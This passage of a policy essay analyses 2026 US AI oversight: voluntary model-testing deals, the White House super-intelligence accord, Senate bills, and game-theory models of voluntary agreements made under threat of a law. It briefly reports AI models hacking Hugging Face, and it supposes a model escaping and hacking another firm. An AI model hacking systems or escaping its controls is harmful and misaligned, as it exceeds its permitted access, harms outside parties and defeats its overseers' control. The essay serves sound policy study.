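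This assumes that taking part protects the developer, and Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt that. Anthropic had a testing agreement from 2024 and had renegotiated it by May, but still lost both models in June. If review lowers the chance of a ban only from 40% to 25%, the developer gains 15 units and loses 30, so it should skip review. When a government uses its powers against companies that cooperate, companies have more reason to fear refusing but also gain less by cooperating. The government then faces the commitment problem described earlier, because it can't easily promise that a model it has tested will stay on the market.

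Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) helps separate pressure from persuasion. Roughly, a proposal is an offer if it makes the other party better off than the normal course of events would, and a threat if it makes that party worse off. Expert testing in return for early access is an offer. A hint that the government will block untested models is a threat, unless it would have blocked them anyway for security reasons. Officials could say that they would have blocked Mythos anyway for such reasons. That argument is weaker for Fable if, as Anthropic said, other public models had similar flaws and stayed on sale.

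None of this makes the agreements a bad idea. A compulsory review with published rules could have slowed releases more than the informal one did. But it would have applied equally to all developers, who would have known the standard in advance and been able to appeal decisions.

### Four layers of checks

Pressure for a law grew over the summer. In July OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and on 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

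On 29 September he invited technology executives to lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The one-page text, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, particularly for cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
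2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no government enforcer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that it also has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Each company can therefore choose who checks it and how. Trump described this as "self-policing", which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts with the government review in the June order. The accord does not give CAISI or the NSA access to any model.

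Mark Zuckerberg was the accord's main author, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The week before, he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, and the idea came from their conversation. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, but they reported the story separately. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

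The companies wrote the rules of this process. Politicians who wanted stricter terms, and anyone an accident might harm, had to respond to a finished text. Solidarity, by contrast, had two months at the Round Table to change the rules before it accepted them.

The six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su and two Palantir executives attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Not signing is poor evidence of a company's view of outside checks. Microsoft, for example, had agreed in May to let CAISI test its unreleased models, and the accord does not call for such testing.

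### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in the Anthropic dispute. After the group met the six companies, the White House published dates for their commitments on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

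| What each company must have | Due by |
|---|---|
| Its own safety-monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal only) | End of January 2027 |

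These commitments remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who reports a year later. The deadline still makes the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether each of the six companies has named an auditor. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, probably before any audit results exist.

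### Warner's bill and the stalled Senate talks

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to pass a binding alternative on the day of the accord. His bill would have required developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release. A Republican objected and blocked it, and Warner promised to keep trying, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. One objection is enough to stop a bill that the Senate takes up by unanimous consent, so the failed attempt is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

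| Measure | Government access before release | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Yes, with no minimum period announced | Voluntary |
| June order | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Voluntary |
| White House accord | None | Voluntary |
| Warner's bill | 45 days | Would have been compulsory |

Warner had told Reuters earlier that month that a set of safety protocols was the only thing Congress could pass before the end of the year. In Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* he criticised another bipartisan bill for concentrating on reports after an incident. His own bill mainly added access before release, which gives the government a chance to find a dangerous ability before anyone can use it, although 45 days would help little if the government had no power to act on what it found.

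Other proposals did include that power. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, incident reports and outside verification, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". In mid-September the bill was waiting for a committee hearing, and its sponsor hoped for a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

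A law looked more likely at the start of September than at the end. On 10 September, Ashley Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that a bill would appear before the November elections. They published this hours before the lunch, so the signing can't have caused the breakdown. Zuckerberg's draft was already circulating among executives, but it is unknown whether it affected the senators.

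### Agreements made under threat of a law

Economists have studied this situation since the 1990s, mostly in environmental policy. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter that can agree on how much to reduce pollution. If they don't agree, the legislature might pass a law. Both prefer an agreement, because a law costs more to pass, enforce and follow. The terms of the agreement depend on how likely a law is and who has more bargaining power, and they can be much weaker than the law would have been.

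In a simplified example with invented numbers, each unit of strictness in safety rules lowers a developer's payoff by 1 and raises the government's by 1. The threatened law, with a strictness of 80, would lower the developer's payoff by 100, including an extra 20 for paperwork and delay. It would raise the government's payoff by only 60, because passing and enforcing the law would use up 20.

If the law has a chance p of passing, the developer expects to lose 100p without an agreement, so it will accept any strictness up to 100p. The government expects to gain 60p, so it will accept any strictness above 60p. Under Nash's rule, equally good bargainers agree on the midpoint, 80p.

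| Chance of the law | Least the government accepts | Most the developer accepts | Agreed strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 30% | 18 | 30 | 24 |
| 50% | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 80% | 48 | 80 | 64 |

An agreement is possible however likely a law is, but its terms are weaker when the law is less likely. If the chance of a law falls from 50% to 10%, the agreed strictness falls from 40 to 8, even though the law itself and the danger from AI have not changed. The existence of an agreement is therefore not evidence that its terms are strict.

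The table assumes that signing removes the threat. Suppose instead that the chance of a law is 30% without an agreement and 20% with one. If the law replaces the agreement when it passes, the developer should accept a strictness of no more than 12.5, compared with 30 if signing ended the threat. A developer has little reason to make large concessions to a president who can't promise what Congress will do. The accord contains no promise about legislation, and its text even includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

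John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett described another way to reach the same kind of bargain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies regulate themselves voluntarily to keep citizens from organising in favour of a law. Organising takes money and effort, so companies need to do only enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose that a campaign for the law costs its supporters 20 and has a probability p of success. If companies have already adopted a strictness of s, winning would gain the supporters 80 − s. They should campaign if p × (80 − s) is more than 20, so companies can prevent a campaign by choosing s = 80 − 20/p. With a 50% chance of success, companies need a strictness of 40. With 30%, they need about 13, and at 25% or below they don't need to adopt any. Companies need to be stricter when campaigning costs less. If a widely reported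 accident cuts the cost of a campaign from 20 to 16, companies facing a 30% chance of a law have to double their strictness to about 27.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on American states. Toxic emissions fell faster between 1988 and 1992 where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that companies cleaned up more when they had more to fear. They also argued that citizens are no worse off when companies act first, since citizens could still have campaigned and chose not to. That conclusion depends on citizens knowing what the companies did. If citizens overestimate how strict a voluntary agreement is, they may give up a worthwhile campaign.

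### Does the theory explain the accord?

The accord's terms fit a weak threat of legislation. In September, many Republicans were reluctant to regulate, and the president opposed strict rules and could veto a bill. The accord leaves out the parts of the proposed laws that would burden developers most: government access, the power to block a model, and penalties. The companies' first moves also resemble those in the model of Maxwell and colleagues. They wrote the text themselves and offered it while Congress was still discussing a law.

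The government's side fits the theory less well. The regulator in Segerson and Miceli's model wants safety and uses the threat of a law to get it. Trump did not want the law, so he had no reason to hold out for anything close to 60p. If a law is worth nothing to the negotiating official, the least he will accept in the example is zero. Any higher minimum has to come from Congress or the public. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said after the signing that Congress would eventually need to legislate, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*, and his remark did more to maintain the threat of a law than anything in the accord.

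A simpler explanation for the accord is that it required little new effort from the signatories. Several already had internal safety teams and published frameworks, and Illinois law will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. A company that must hire an auditor within about a year gives up little by promising to do it sooner. Better evidence that the threat of legislation influences the companies would come from how they respond when that threat changes. If Congress gets close to passing a strict bill in 2027 and the companies then add penalties or government access to the accord, the threat is probably responsible. It would also support the theory if a bill dies and the companies then miss the January dates.

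The testing agreements fit the theory differently because Segerson and Miceli's threat is a law, which takes months to pass and applies to everyone, while an export control can take effect in a day and apply to one company. The executive branch could threaten an export control without Congress, and in June it obtained terms from Anthropic on releases of future models that the September accord does not include. Although the administration publicly opposed regulation, it posed a more serious threat to a single developer in 2026 than legislation did.

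### Have developers kept earlier promises?

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects such as outside testing, security and research into risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that someone would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

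These scores measure disclosure, so they may understate what the companies did. A developer could guard its weights well and publish nothing about it, perhaps for security reasons. But a promise that outsiders can't check gives them little reason for confidence. The accord has the same weakness, because the auditor reports to the company's board and the findings don't have to be published.

The record on other promises is also mixed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. The evaluation group METR found that 12 of the 20 had published frameworks by March 2025. This promise was easy to check because it had a clear deadline and required a public document. Keeping to a framework is harder than publishing one. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing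 Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a safety report. Google published one about three weeks after the release.

Like the White House accord, the Responsible Care safety programme began without outside penalties. American chemical companies set it up after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. They suggested that the programme attracted companies that wanted its reputation without doing the work.

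Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that Responsible Care raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but cut accidents by roughly two thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If AI companies behave the same way, the accord should work best against failures that embarrass or injure the developer, such as a model that escapes and hacks another firm. It should do less about harms that fall on strangers and are hard to trace to one model.

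### When developers ask for binding rules

The theory's assumption that companies want weak rules and governments want strict ones was partly backwards in September 2026. Amodei and Altman had pushed for government guardrails while Trump preferred a light touch, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump found their push suspicious and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

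Industries have asked for regulation before, usually because they expected to gain from it. In the 1920s, American aviation companies lobbied for federal safety rules because passengers were afraid to fly, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926.

An AI developer could also want a law that makes its competitors be careful. Suppose a developer loses 20 in business if it alone slows down, but gains 10 if every developer does, because a disaster becomes less likely. A law that binds everyone is worth 10 to it. A voluntary pledge is worth keeping only if the developer thinks the chance that the others will keep it too is above two-thirds. A developer could reasonably doubt that, because the record on earlier commitments is so mixed.

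Such a company would welcome a law, which changes its decision about whether to sign a weak accord. Suppose the law is worth 30 to the company and signing the accord is worth 2, perhaps in goodwill from the president. The company should sign only if doing so lowers the chance of a law by less than about 7 percentage points. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed. Their reasons are not public, but the clause about turning the accord into law may have reassured them. They also had reason to avoid offending the administration after what had happened in March and June.

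Developers risk little by publicly calling for regulation when a law is unlikely, and "regulation" can mean very different things. The main bills in both houses would also override some state AI laws, including, under the House package, the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A developer could support such a bill for its pre-emption and care little about its safety terms. Congressman Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. These are among the less burdensome terms, and neither would let the government stop a release.

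Developers and officials who agree that testing is needed can still disagree about who controls it. Altman accepted extensive testing but objected to the government choosing OpenAI's customers. Anthropic wanted stricter rules on AI but considered the export order imposed on it unjustified. The government was also divided. Senators drafted a power to block models, while the president praised self-policing and his Commerce Department blocked two models. Such disputes are only partly about how strict the rules should be. A developer that would accept a strict published rule may reject a milder one if officials can decide case by case when to apply it.
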